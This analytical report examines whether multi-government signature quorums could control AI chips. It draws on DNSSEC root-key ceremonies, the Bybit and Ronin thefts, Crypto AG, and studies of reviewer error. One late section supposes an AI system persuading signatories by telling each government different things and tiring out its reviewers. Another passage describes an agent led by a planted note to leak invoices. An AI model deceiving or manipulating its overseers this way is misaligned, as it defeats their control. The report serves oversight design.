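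To limit self-interested votes, the UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully, but Security Council Report describes this clause as dormant for decades. In March 2026, Liechtenstein and thirteen other states tried to revive the clause by circulating a draft resolution that would define "party to a dispute". A chip could enforce a similar rule by ignoring the signature of the government that had asked for a training run. Excluding governments with an interest in refusing would be much harder, since every rival of the applicant has one.

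A veto in the UN Security Council blocks collective action through the council, but it does not always prevent the action. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the council's authorisation, because NATO members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. The General Assembly has also worked around deadlocks, for example by setting up a body in 2016 to help investigate serious crimes in Syria, although the Assembly cannot bind states as the council can. A chip that needed a signature to run would be much harder to work around, whether the blocked action was a reckless training run or an urgent defence.

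## Can the keys be kept? Custody, loss and theft

A government that loses its private key cannot approve anything, which looks to others like a refusal. A thief who copies the key can approve actions in the government's name, and those approvals look like the government's own. Key custody is meant to prevent both, and covers everything people do to create, store, use, back up, replace and destroy a key.

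No government holds a key to another's AI chips, so the evidence must come from other fields. The best-documented case is the key that protects the internet's address book. Volunteers from many countries have helped guard it since 2010, and its operator publishes the rules, the volunteers' names and a record of each use.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let a computer check that nobody has altered an answer on the way. The chain of checks starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .de. Verisign, the American company that maintains the list, signs it with working keys that it changes every quarter. A single private key, the root key signing key, signs those working keys. A thief who had the root key and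 could also interfere with internet traffic could pass off false addresses as genuine. If the root key were lost and nobody replaced it, the signatures would expire and names would stop working for everyone whose software checks signatures.

ICANN, the Californian non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, looks after the key through a function called IANA. It keeps equivalent equipment at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), each site has seven "crypto officers", and three of them must take part before anyone can use the key. Seven other people hold shares for restoring the key from a backup, and five of them must take part to do so. None of the 21 may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. They come from 17 countries, including China, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, according to IANA's *Trusted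 Community Representatives*.

The analogy with rival governments has clear limits. The holders are engineers who all want a working internet, and they don't judge whether a request is dangerous. There is also only one private key, and several devices each hold a complete copy. The officers unlock a device together to produce a single signature, and computers around the world check only that signature, not how many officers took part.

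### Creation, storage and backup

A key is most exposed when someone creates it. An insider could copy it, or a faulty random-number generator could produce one that the generator's designer can guess. IANA creates root keys only at planned ceremonies, in front of witnesses. It generates them inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. Witnesses can confirm that staff followed the script and that the public key later in use is the one the device produced. They can't tell whether the random numbers were unpredictable, so they still have to trust the device's designer.

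The main danger in storage is that somebody quietly takes the device or switches it on. Slides from RIPE NCC (2020), the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, describe the layers of protection. The device sits in a safe with seismic sensors. A second safe contains deposit boxes, each holding one officer's smart card, and the officers take the metal keys to these boxes home. Two designated people must act together to open the room. IANA sets the same PIN, 11223344, on every smart card and prints it in its public policy. The PIN therefore protects nothing, and security depends on the safes, the metal keys and the people watching.

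A key stored in only one device can be lost if that device fails, but every backup is another copy that someone could steal. IANA therefore encrypts the backups with a second key and splits that second key among the seven recovery holders. A thief would need both a backup and five of the shares. Recovery is still possible if two holders lose their shares, and the holders must prove once a year that they still have them.

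Copies are also vulnerable in transit. IANA's staff carry them between the sites in sealed, numbered bags, and nobody may use a new key until every copy has arrived. If staff lose track of a single bag, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Discarding a key is easy before anyone relies on it, but would be much harder once chips in several countries depend on it.

Five governments could borrow most of these arrangements for their own keys and add a test that is easier than IANA's yearly inventory. Each government could sign a random number every month and publish the result. This would prove that the key still existed and worked, but not that nobody else had a copy.

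### A signing ceremony

IANA normally uses the root key four times a year, at key signing ceremonies. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it wants to use in the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

On the day, the officers gather in the secure room with ICANN and Verisign staff, outside auditors and sometimes guests. Staff open both safes. Each officer unlocks a deposit box and takes out a smart card, while staff remove the security module from its sealed bag and connect it to a laptop with no network connection. The officers' cards go into the device one at a time. The third card activates it, and the officers must stay until it is switched off. Staff load Verisign's file and compare its hash with the one Verisign supplied, so everyone present knows it is the right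 file. After the device signs the file, staff switch it off, seal the equipment and cards in fresh bags, lock the safes and send the signed file to Verisign.

The event takes two or three hours, but it can't happen unless people travel to it. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a description of the volunteers' duties, officers must keep a valid passport and, if they need one, an American visa, and must be able to reach a site within two or three days in an emergency. The holders are spread across the world, but both sets of equipment are in the United States.

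The three-officer rule cannot physically stop the organisation that owns the safe, because all seven smart cards for a site are already inside it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if officers cannot come and there is no time to wait, staff film themselves, drill open the deposit boxes and sign without the officers. Anyone who controlled the building could do the same. The rule does ensure that a secret use of the key would leave drilled boxes and broken seals behind.

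An AI scheme could avoid this weakness if each government kept its private key on its own territory, as the multisignature designs assume. No single building would then contain a quorum of keys. But nobody outside a government would see how well it guarded its key, and a careless government would put the others at risk.

### The disruptions of 2020

IANA (2020) told a workshop in June 2020 that its staff had for ten years solved every problem on the day of the ceremony and had never needed the spare day they always booked. After those ten years, two ceremonies in a row went wrong.

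The first ceremony was due on 12 February 2020. The day before, a safe malfunctioned during work to upgrade the locks inside it, and the key's owners could not get at what they needed. The ceremony took place four days late.

The pandemic disrupted the second ceremony, as The Register reported in *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the key holders are spread around the world to reduce risk, but this made it hard for them to attend when flights stopped. In March, Kim Davies, the head of IANA, asked the technical community about several options. One was to use three officers' credentials without the officers present, either by getting their metal keys in advance or by drilling open the boxes that held the credentials.

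Some people objected, including Myasoedov (2020), who wrote that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole system of outside representatives and saw no other source of trust in the process. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that trust should not rest on the officers alone, because anyone could watch the ceremonies and an outside firm audited them. Both had a point, since video and audits can show afterwards that staff behaved well, but only an absent officer's locked box could have stopped them from going ahead without that officer.

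ICANN's board considered contingency plans for the key signing ceremony on 16 April 2020 (*Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*, 2020). A week later, a handful of staff held the ceremony in El Segundo instead of Culpeper. Domain Incite reported that four officers had posted their keys in tamper-evident bags, each to a different member of staff, who stood in for them while the officers watched online. The officers for El Segundo lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States.

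The staff signed enough material that day for nine months instead of three, and IANA held back the later signatures until Verisign needed them. They did the same in February 2021. As a result, only one ceremony took place between April 2020 and October 2021, a gap of nearly 18 months, according to the dates in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

Signing ahead was a sensible way to keep the internet running because nobody wanted the option of refusing the next quarter's signatures, but the purpose of the AI chip scheme is to provide that option. If governments signed nine months of weekly licences before a pandemic, they could not pause the chips during those months unless whoever stored the licences agreed to withhold them. A thief who stole the stored licences could also keep the chips running without a private key.

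### When a holder dies or defects

Over a decade or more, some holders will die, retire or fall out with the others. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who discovered a serious flaw in the DNS, held one of the seven recovery shares from 2010 until his death in 2021. Until his successor took over in 2022, six holders remained, one more than recovery required. IANA keeps a list of vetted backups for such vacancies, and its most recent list had twelve people.

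A holder who retires is supposed to attend a last ceremony and hand over to the successor in person. An officer who turned against ICANN would not do this, but would have only a metal key to a box inside a guarded room, and IANA could replace the lock.

A government that left an AI agreement would keep a working private key. If each government has a separate key, the update that removes the departing government's public key from the chips also needs a quorum. Under a 4-of-5 rule, all four remaining governments would have to sign the update, and under a 5-of-5 rule the departing government could veto its own removal. Its signature would still count on any chip that had not received the update, such as one that had been in a warehouse for a year.

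### Replacing the key and destroying the old one

The older a key gets, the more time thieves have had to steal it and the better computers have become at breaking it. IANA plans for a root key to last about five years. It created KSK-2017 in October 2016 and put it into service in October 2018. The key signed until October 2026.

The delay was due partly to the pandemic and later to a manufacturer ending support for its hardware. IANA created a successor key, KSK-2023, in April 2023 and copied it to the second site three months later. The key was not lost or stolen, but IANA abandoned it because the security modules that held it were nearing the end of the manufacturer's support, according to Wessels and Arends in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. IANA had to choose a new make of device and start again with KSK-2024.

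The change to KSK-2024 finally took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems were affected (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry). The reported failures were small. According to Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an administrator wrote that servers running an old version of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed names and that email had piled up. The owner of a home router found that its software had only the old key.

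These few failures came after almost two years of warning, since ICANN had published the new public key in January 2025. AI chips that had missed an update would likewise reject genuine signatures from a new key, and any that needed a signature to run would stop.

ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and IANA has scheduled a ceremony to delete it on 29 April. The risk at this last stage of custody is that somebody forgets a copy. IANA keeps no archive of private keys. After a thirty-day waiting period, it must destroy a retired key at each site's next ceremony. It also destroys old security modules, including four in 2026. These steps can account for every copy IANA knows about, but no procedure can prove that there were no others, so the public key also has to be removed from every device that trusts it.

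### One lost key

The root key has never been lost, but specialists have lost others. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, encrypted the votes in its 2025 election so that nobody could read them without combining the private keys of all three trustees. This prevented any two trustees from secretly reading the ballots, but one trustee permanently lost his key. On 21 November the association announced that it could not obtain the result, and it held the election again with a rule that any two of the three trustees would be enough.

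If each trustee has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 3 per cent of the time and a 2-of-3 rule only 0.03 per cent. Switching to 2-of-3 is plainly worth it for a professional society, even though it makes theft easier. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, thieves get enough keys about once in 3,400 elections under 2-of-3, compared with once in a million under 3-of-3.

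The trustees' keys decrypted votes rather than signing anything, and the association could ask its members to vote again. A 5-of-5 rule for AI chips would have no such remedy, because if one government lost its key, the other four could not sign the update to replace it. Every chip would keep its current rules until they expired, and somebody would then have to replace the hardware or use an emergency procedure that bypassed the quorum. Any such procedure would give attackers a second way in. A rule that requires every signature therefore needs every key backed up in at least two places before the first chip ships.

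### Five keys within one company's reach

The Ronin theft shows how a quorum can shrink without anyone changing the rule. Ronin was a blockchain network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*, and players moved money in and out of the network through a "bridge". Nine validators held keys to the bridge, and any five could release the money. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine.

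In November 2021, the Axie DAO, which ran a fifth validator, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf because the company was struggling with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, attackers broke into Sky Mavis, took control of its four keys and used the permission to get the fifth signature. They stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed currency, together worth roughly $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user could not make a withdrawal. The FBI blamed hackers working for North Korea.

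The design was meant to force a thief to compromise five validators, but compromising one company was enough. This weakness came from a minor, temporary convenience that was reasonable at the time. Governments in an AI scheme would face similar temptations. A small state with few specialists might ask an ally to run its signing device, or a ministry might let a contractor keep its key during an office move.

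Sky Mavis responded by raising the quorum from five of nine validators to eight. An attacker with the same five signatures would then have needed three more, but any two missing validators could stop all withdrawals. Regularly checking who could use each key would also have helped, by exposing the old permission.

Thefts of cryptocurrency keys are an imperfect guide to the risks for AI authorisation keys. Ronin's keys had to sign automatically, day and night, so they were on computers connected to the internet. A government that approves one training run a week can keep its key in a safe and take it out for an hour, as IANA does. Weekly licences are equally easy to sign offline, but licences that expire every few minutes would need keys as exposed as Ronin's.

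### Compromise from below

A shared supplier can also compromise several keys at once, and the key holders may not notice, because each of them may be following every rule.

Governments have bought compromised cryptographic equipment before. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries during and after the Cold War, including India and Pakistan, which had fought several wars with each other. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and rigged many of the machines so that their own experts could break the codes. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The full story came out only in February 2020, when *The Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters published it from internal histories.

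India and Pakistan would not willingly have helped each other, so they would have seemed ideal signatories under the argument for rivals, but both relied on the same supplier, Crypto AG, which a third party owned. Its machines encrypted messages and did not sign anything, so the analogy applies only to buying the equipment, not to using it. A rigged signing device could do at least as much damage, because it might create private keys that its maker could predict and use to sign for every customer. The Soviet Union and China did not trust Crypto AG and did not buy its machines, which suggests that great powers would insist on making their own devices.

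Shared software can create a similar risk by accident. In 2023, researchers at Fireblocks, a company that safeguards cryptocurrency, reported flaws in several widely used methods of producing threshold signatures. More than fifteen digital wallet providers had used vulnerable software. Broadly, the software failed to check some of the values that participants sent one another. By sending specially chosen values, one dishonest participant could learn a little about the others' key shares each time they signed together, until it could rebuild the whole private key and sign without the others, even if the quorum was three or four. The flaws affected methods older than FROST, and providers could fix them with an update, but different companies had made the same mistake because they had followed the same published designs.

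Governments may suspect a hidden weakness in the signing equipment even if there is none. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie cite long-running suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American standards, the DES cipher and a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator matters more for custody, because anyone who can predict its output can predict the keys made with it. Aarne and Petrie expect such weaknesses to be even harder to find in physical defences than in cryptography. They recommend that rivals design the equipment together and justify every design choice to each other, so that an odd choice stands out.

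They also suggest inspecting a random sample of finished AI chips in great detail. If inspectors examine one in a thousand and a saboteur has slipped in a thousand bad chips, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Signing devices are far fewer, so governments could examine a much larger share of them. If a government buys twenty devices, five of which have been altered, and takes apart ten at random, it has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. Sampling can catch sabotage on the production line, but it does little against a case like Crypto AG, where every device matches a design that is itself compromised.

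Buying from different makers helps with both problems, and the quorum determines how many makers are enough. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three governments to authorise an action or to block one, so no maker should supply more than two of the five, which means using at least three makers. Under 4-of-5, a maker that supplied three governments could not forge an authorisation on its own, but a fault in the devices of only two could block every authorisation. To prevent one maker's fault from doing this, the five governments would need five makers that don't share underlying software.

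### When more guards make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) against relying on redundancy, the natural response to all these failures. Here, that would mean adding more key holders, checks and backups. Sagan was considering proposals to protect American nuclear sites with more guards after the attacks of September 2001, and he described three ways the extra guards could backfire.

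The extra guards can introduce a shared failure, because any one of them might be working for the terrorists. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being disloyal, a force of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of including a traitor, and a force of a hundred nearly 10 per cent. People may also work less carefully when they believe others will catch their mistakes. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, such as keeping more dangerous material on site.

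A quorum partly defends against the first problem, since one disloyal signatory cannot authorise anything alone. But one can still leak a confidential training plan, and under the flawed threshold software one could also steal the key. Adding key holders also makes theft easier if the quorum stays the same. If each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, a thief gets at least three keys out of five about 0.1 per cent of the time, and at least three out of nine about 0.8 per cent of the time.

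Sagan's other two mechanisms are harder to quantify but probably matter more for signatories. Ronin's users had nine validators to reassure them, and nobody noticed the theft for almost a week. A government might likewise permit a riskier training run because four others are supposed to have examined it. Redundancy can still be useful, as IANA's sixth recovery holder was when the seventh died. But the benefit comes from holders who can fail independently and who know that their own check matters, and adding names to the list does not ensure either.

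### If the thief is a state or an AI system

IANA's precautions protect well against burglars and dishonest employees. A state has more time and more ways to reach the keys. It could place an agent inside a manufacturer years before the first key existed, copy one government's key and wait for the chance to copy another. The usual answer is to detect the theft and replace the key. IANA calls undetected theft "completely unacceptable" in its policy, and uses sealed bags and yearly inventories mainly to reveal it. Ansari similarly argues that equipment for governing AI should reliably show tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no device can withstand a determined state.

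Evidence that a key has been stolen is useful only if the owner can act on it before the thief uses the key. KSK-2024 took two and a half years to go from creation to use. That change was planned, but even in an emergency somebody would have to get a new public key into every device. AI chips could carry a spare public key for each government from the start, with the matching private key locked away at a different site and made by a different supplier. After a theft, the governments would only have to sign an order to switch. Chips could also wait for a day after receiving an approval, while every signature appeared on a public list, so that a government could raise the alarm if it saw a signature it had never made. The wait would matter little before a training run that takes months, but it could be too long for an urgent security repair.

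A capable AI system would shorten the time needed to steal a key. Refreshing key shares once a year works only if a thief needs more than a year to steal enough of them. Software that could find an unknown flaw in one government's network could search all five governments' networks at once, and the safe interval between refreshes might shrink to days. It could also imitate a minister's voice on the telephone, or persuade a tired official to make an exception.

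Keys kept offline, in a room that people must enter in person, would best resist this sort of attacker. The emergency measures of 2020 would be weaker, because officers watched over a video link while other people used their cards, and a good enough fake video could have shown them a ceremony that was not taking place. Governments could prepare for the next pandemic by stationing a few trusted deputies near each device, so that somebody could still enter the room.

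Finally, AI could weaken the separation between suppliers. Five governments might commission signing software from five companies that all use the same AI model to write it. A mistake the model tends to make, or a flaw someone trained it to insert, could then appear in every version. To keep the versions independent, each government would have to ask its supplier who worked on the code and which AI models they used.

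## Do signatories know what they are signing?

Attackers do not need to steal keys if they can trick the key holders into signing. On 21 February 2025, attackers used this kind of trick to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet that required at least three approvals to release any of it. Authorised signers gave those approvals, and the wallet counted their signatures correctly.

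### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

The signers at Bybit thought they were approving a routine transfer from the company's offline wallet to the online wallet it used for daily business. They reviewed it on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and attackers had altered that page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, infer that the page showed the intended transfer while a different request went to the signers' devices. That request gave the attackers control of the offline wallet, which they emptied, taking 401,347 ether and other assets.

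The signers' devices had their own small screens, which might have revealed the switch. Rivas and colleagues do not know what those screens showed. Some models would have displayed the real request, but mostly as long strings of letters and digits, and others could not have displayed it readably. One field differed from an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had signed a legitimate request with the same setting in January, so a signer who noticed the difference might have thought it normal.

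The security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's systems and found no break-in at Bybit itself (DL News, *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*). Safe later blamed an infected laptop belonging to one of its developers (CryptoSlate, *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*). Sikder (2025) reported that the code disappeared from Safe's systems two minutes after the theft (*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

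In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM), Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis says the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device, a practice called blind signing. Rivas and colleagues agree but also blame the wallet, which could do far more than Bybit needed. A wallet that could only make simple transfers could have shown each one in plain words. They suggest a separate service that checks every transaction against fixed rules.

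A larger quorum would have done little to protect Bybit, because the extra signers would have looked at the same altered page. Governments that reviewed training runs through one shared website would have the same weakness. Each should open the file with its own software, compute the hash on its own machine and compare it with the hash on its signing device. A fixed form for training runs would also help, because it would have no field for changing the list of signatories. Bybit could not reverse the transfer, but a training run lasts months, so governments that discovered the trick in the first week could still stop the run if the chips accepted a cancellation.

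### What reviewers miss

An accurate display helps only if the signer understands it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested experienced users of cryptocurrency wallets on six simulated requests. One group saw a standard signing screen, and the other also saw a plain-language explanation and a colour-coded risk warning. In the first group, 36.5 per cent signed a request that gave away unlimited access to their tokens, and 32.7 per cent signed a fraudulent one. In the second, the figures were 9.8 and 17.7 per cent. The paper reports 128 participants, but these percentages fit 103, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

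People using the standard screen were about as confident in their decision on the fraudulent request as on a harmless login, at roughly 3.9 out of 5 for each. A signatory's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether it has understood a request. The explanations also give attackers a new target, because altering them could mislead everyone who relied on them, and one participant said a wrong explanation would be worse than none.

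A request can also be accurate and readable but still mislead, because the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) whose user wants it to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file, which has an ordinary-looking name, to the correct recipient, the auditor.

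Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
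| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and it is less certain that rearranging the information helped. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

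The owner of a data centre could exploit the same weakness over several months. Five governments might approve a biology model in March, extra training data in June and the model's release in September, even though none would have approved all three together. Each request should therefore include a record of the earlier requests it builds on.

A quorum reduces these errors only to the extent that signatories make them independently. Suppose each of five signatories approves 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests, the rate for reviewers with the best screen. A 4-of-5 rule would then let through 1.4 per cent of unsafe requests if the signatories' errors were independent, and 24.2 per cent if they all made the same errors. For five governments reading the same file, the rate would probably fall somewhere in between.

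Shared software would push them towards the higher figure. People tend to accept even wrong suggestions from a system, which is known as automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). If all five governments used one AI tool to summarise a thousand-page training plan, a single bad summary could mislead them all. A human check might not catch it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident but missed hidden defects. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

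### Does a second signatory look as hard as the first?

Qin and Duan, and separately Hossain and colleagues, tested people who decided alone, so their results don't show whether a second reviewer catches the first one's mistakes or relaxes because somebody has already looked. The later signers at Bybit did not prevent the theft, but they had little chance to, because the page they saw had been altered. Sagan warns that extra guards can make each guard less careful, which suggests that a government will read less closely if four signatures are already on the file.

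Governments could deal with this by deciding separately. Each would combine its decision with a random number and publish only the hash, and all five would then reveal their decisions at the same moment. They could also add test requests that contain a known flaw and carry a serial number no chip would accept. A government that approved one would discover that its review was failing before it approved something dangerous.

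State signatories would have experts, weeks to check a request and a strong reason to be careful, so their error rates can't be predicted from those of volunteers who spent half a minute on each request. The volunteers are a closer comparison for the person who gives final authorisation. A minister would probably sign based on a two-page memo, much as Bybit's signers relied on a web page, and would depend entirely on whoever wrote it.

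### Judging a training run without learning its secrets

Unlike Bybit, which was entitled to see every detail of its own transfer, a foreign official has no right to see every detail of a training run. Sastry and colleagues point out that people with votes or vetoes need to know a run's relevant features, but some of these may be sensitive for individuals or companies. They conclude that the information given to signatories would have to be limited very carefully.

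If signatories came from rival states, military secrets would also be at risk. If a model will be trained on virus data, a list of that data would help a signatory distinguish vaccine research from weapons research, but it would also show a rival what the other country's scientists know. A signatory might also need to know about a new training method, because it could be the main reason the model will be more capable than its size suggests, but that method might be the developer's most valuable trade secret.

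Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs as one solution. The owner might publish a hash of the training data, then prove that the data contains none of the virus sequences on a forbidden list. Signatories would learn nothing else about the data. But the proof would not establish that the chips will train on that data, and it could not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Ansari reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs.

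Attestation by trusted hardware, such as the signed statements of a flexHEG chip, can tie a claim to a computation that took place. According to Ansari, it could in principle show that a developer ran a certain safety test and got a certain score, or kept a forbidden dataset out of training, without revealing the model's weights. In the research Ansari reviewed, attestation on Nvidia's H100 chip did not yet work across several chips, while large training runs use thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into SGX, an older system of this kind on Intel's processors. Even if the hardware is secure, a model with a good score may have a dangerous ability that the test didn't cover.

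Inspectors could also replay part of the training. The developer would save the weights at intervals and record the data used between saves. The inspectors would pick some intervals, repeat the computation and check that they got the same weights. This can show that a model came from the declared data and method, but not that it is safe.

Shavit proposes running such checks on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets. The same cluster could run each signatory's own safety tests, which the developer would not have seen and could not prepare the model to pass. Rivals would first have to agree on whose chips to use, and the model's owner would have to trust the cluster with the weights. The test results could also reveal secrets. If a test found that the model could break into power stations, the rival would learn that the owner had a new weapon.

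Ansari judges that attestation and proofs of training still need research and development before they are good enough for governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable evaluation and the verification of training data, computing workloads and model properties as unsolved problems.

Most of these methods are also better suited to an existing model than to a planned one. Before training starts, signatories can only predict the danger from the training inputs. The amount of computation is probably the easiest input to verify, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. Ansari describes several ways to get a more capable model without crossing a computation threshold, such as training an existing model further, transferring abilities from a larger one, or using more computation when the model answers questions.

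Governments could get better evidence by approving a training run in stages. They might sign for the first tenth of the computation, test the partly trained model on the shared cluster, and decide whether to sign for the next stage. Some abilities might still appear only at the end, or after release when users connect the model to other tools.

### How many requests can people review?

Reviewers who see too many requests stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares asking a person to approve five of a coding agent's actions a day with asking them to approve five hundred. Five hundred requests provide more oversight but lead to a worse outcome, because each request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and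 Perplexity both call this approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Some people give up on review altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses, users had let an agent approve its own actions when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Review can also fail without anyone noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it may become a reflex long before a harmful request arrives.

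If an agent makes 500 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 83 hours. That would require 14 reviewers, assuming each can do six hours of careful work a day. If five governments each checked every request, they would need 70 reviewers for this one agent, and about 70,000 for a company with a thousand such agents.

The table repeats the calculation for other acts, assuming 250 working days a year. The request numbers and review times are invented, though 500 requests a day per agent matches the busier arrangement in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

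| Act | Requests | Review time for each | Reviewers per government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 100 a year | 600 hours | 40 |
| Release or transfer of model weights | 50 a year | 600 hours | 20 |
| Change to the chips' ruleset | 10 a year | 1,500 hours | 10 |
| One weekly licence for all chips | 52 a year | 30 hours | 1 |
| Separate weekly licences for 1,000 data centres | 52,000 a year | 2 hours | 69 |
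| Every step that 1,000 agents ask about | 500,000 a day | 10 minutes | 13,900 |

The first four acts are rare enough for a quorum. A team of ten could review a training run in two weeks, a tolerable delay for a project that takes months. If there were a thousand large runs a year instead of a hundred, each government would need 400 reviewers. A great power could hire that many, but a small country might have to copy an ally's decision, so its signature would add no independent check. On these figures, governments could also staff reviews of separate licences for each data centre, but a reviewer who handles three a day, nearly all of them routine, will be tempted to approve them without looking.

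No government could review every step an agent takes. Cutting each review to 33 seconds, the time reviewers took with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, would reduce the staff needed from 13,900 to about 770. But reviewers working at that speed approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. A quorum could still cover a short list of exceptional steps, such as disabling part of an electricity grid.

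Software would have to check the remaining actions against rules that the signatories had approved. People would then review the rules a few times a year instead of reviewing thousands of actions a day. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic monitor of this kind, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of cases in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

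### When an AI system makes the case

An AI system could help its owner win approval by drafting the request and answering officials' questions. A system with its own aims might do the same for itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to give them harmless-looking summaries that they will trust too readily. These predictions are about people who supervise AI agents, and officials with weeks to decide should be harder to tire out. Limiting how many requests each applicant can make in a year would protect officials further, because nobody could hide a dangerous request among dozens of harmless ones.

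Persuasion is harder to limit. Rival signatories offer some protection, since an argument that appeals to Washington may alarm Beijing. But a system that talked to each government privately could tell one that the model would strengthen its economy and another that refusing would leave it behind. Governments could require applicants to answer every question in writing and send each answer to all five capitals, so that officials could compare what each had been told. The officials who decide could also refuse to talk to the system they are judging, and leave the testing to a separate team that reports only the results.

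## Can a signature bind whoever holds the hardware?

Five governments can refuse to sign a training plan, but their refusal achieves nothing if the chips run anyway. The government of the state where the chips are located can close the building to outsiders and have its best engineers work on the hardware for months. A quorum restrains that government only if the chips will not run without valid signatures, and if bypassing this lock is slow, expensive or easy to notice.

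### From the seal to the clock

The guarantee processor can block an AI chip most reliably if it sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this arrangement an interlock. A processor beside the path would have to rely on readings that the owner might falsify. The most promising place for outside developers to put the processor is the network card, which carries data between machines and which operators can already replace.

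An owner could try to rewire the chip to work without the guarantee processor, so a sealed enclosure surrounds both. Its wall can contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if anyone drills through it. Sensors monitor the mesh, and a battery keeps them working when the power is off. The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from one modern AI chip, and any opening for air or liquid is a possible way in. A seal around a whole rack of chips is quicker to develop than one around each chip, but a single break-in then gives access to all of them, and technicians can't replace a failed part without opening the seal.

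When the sensors detect a break-in, the device has to erase its keys and disable the chip before the intruder can stop it. A false alarm would therefore destroy a working chip. If this happened to one chip in a thousand each year (an invented rate), a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually.

The clock also has to be inside the enclosure, because a one-week licence would never run out if the owner could stop the clock.

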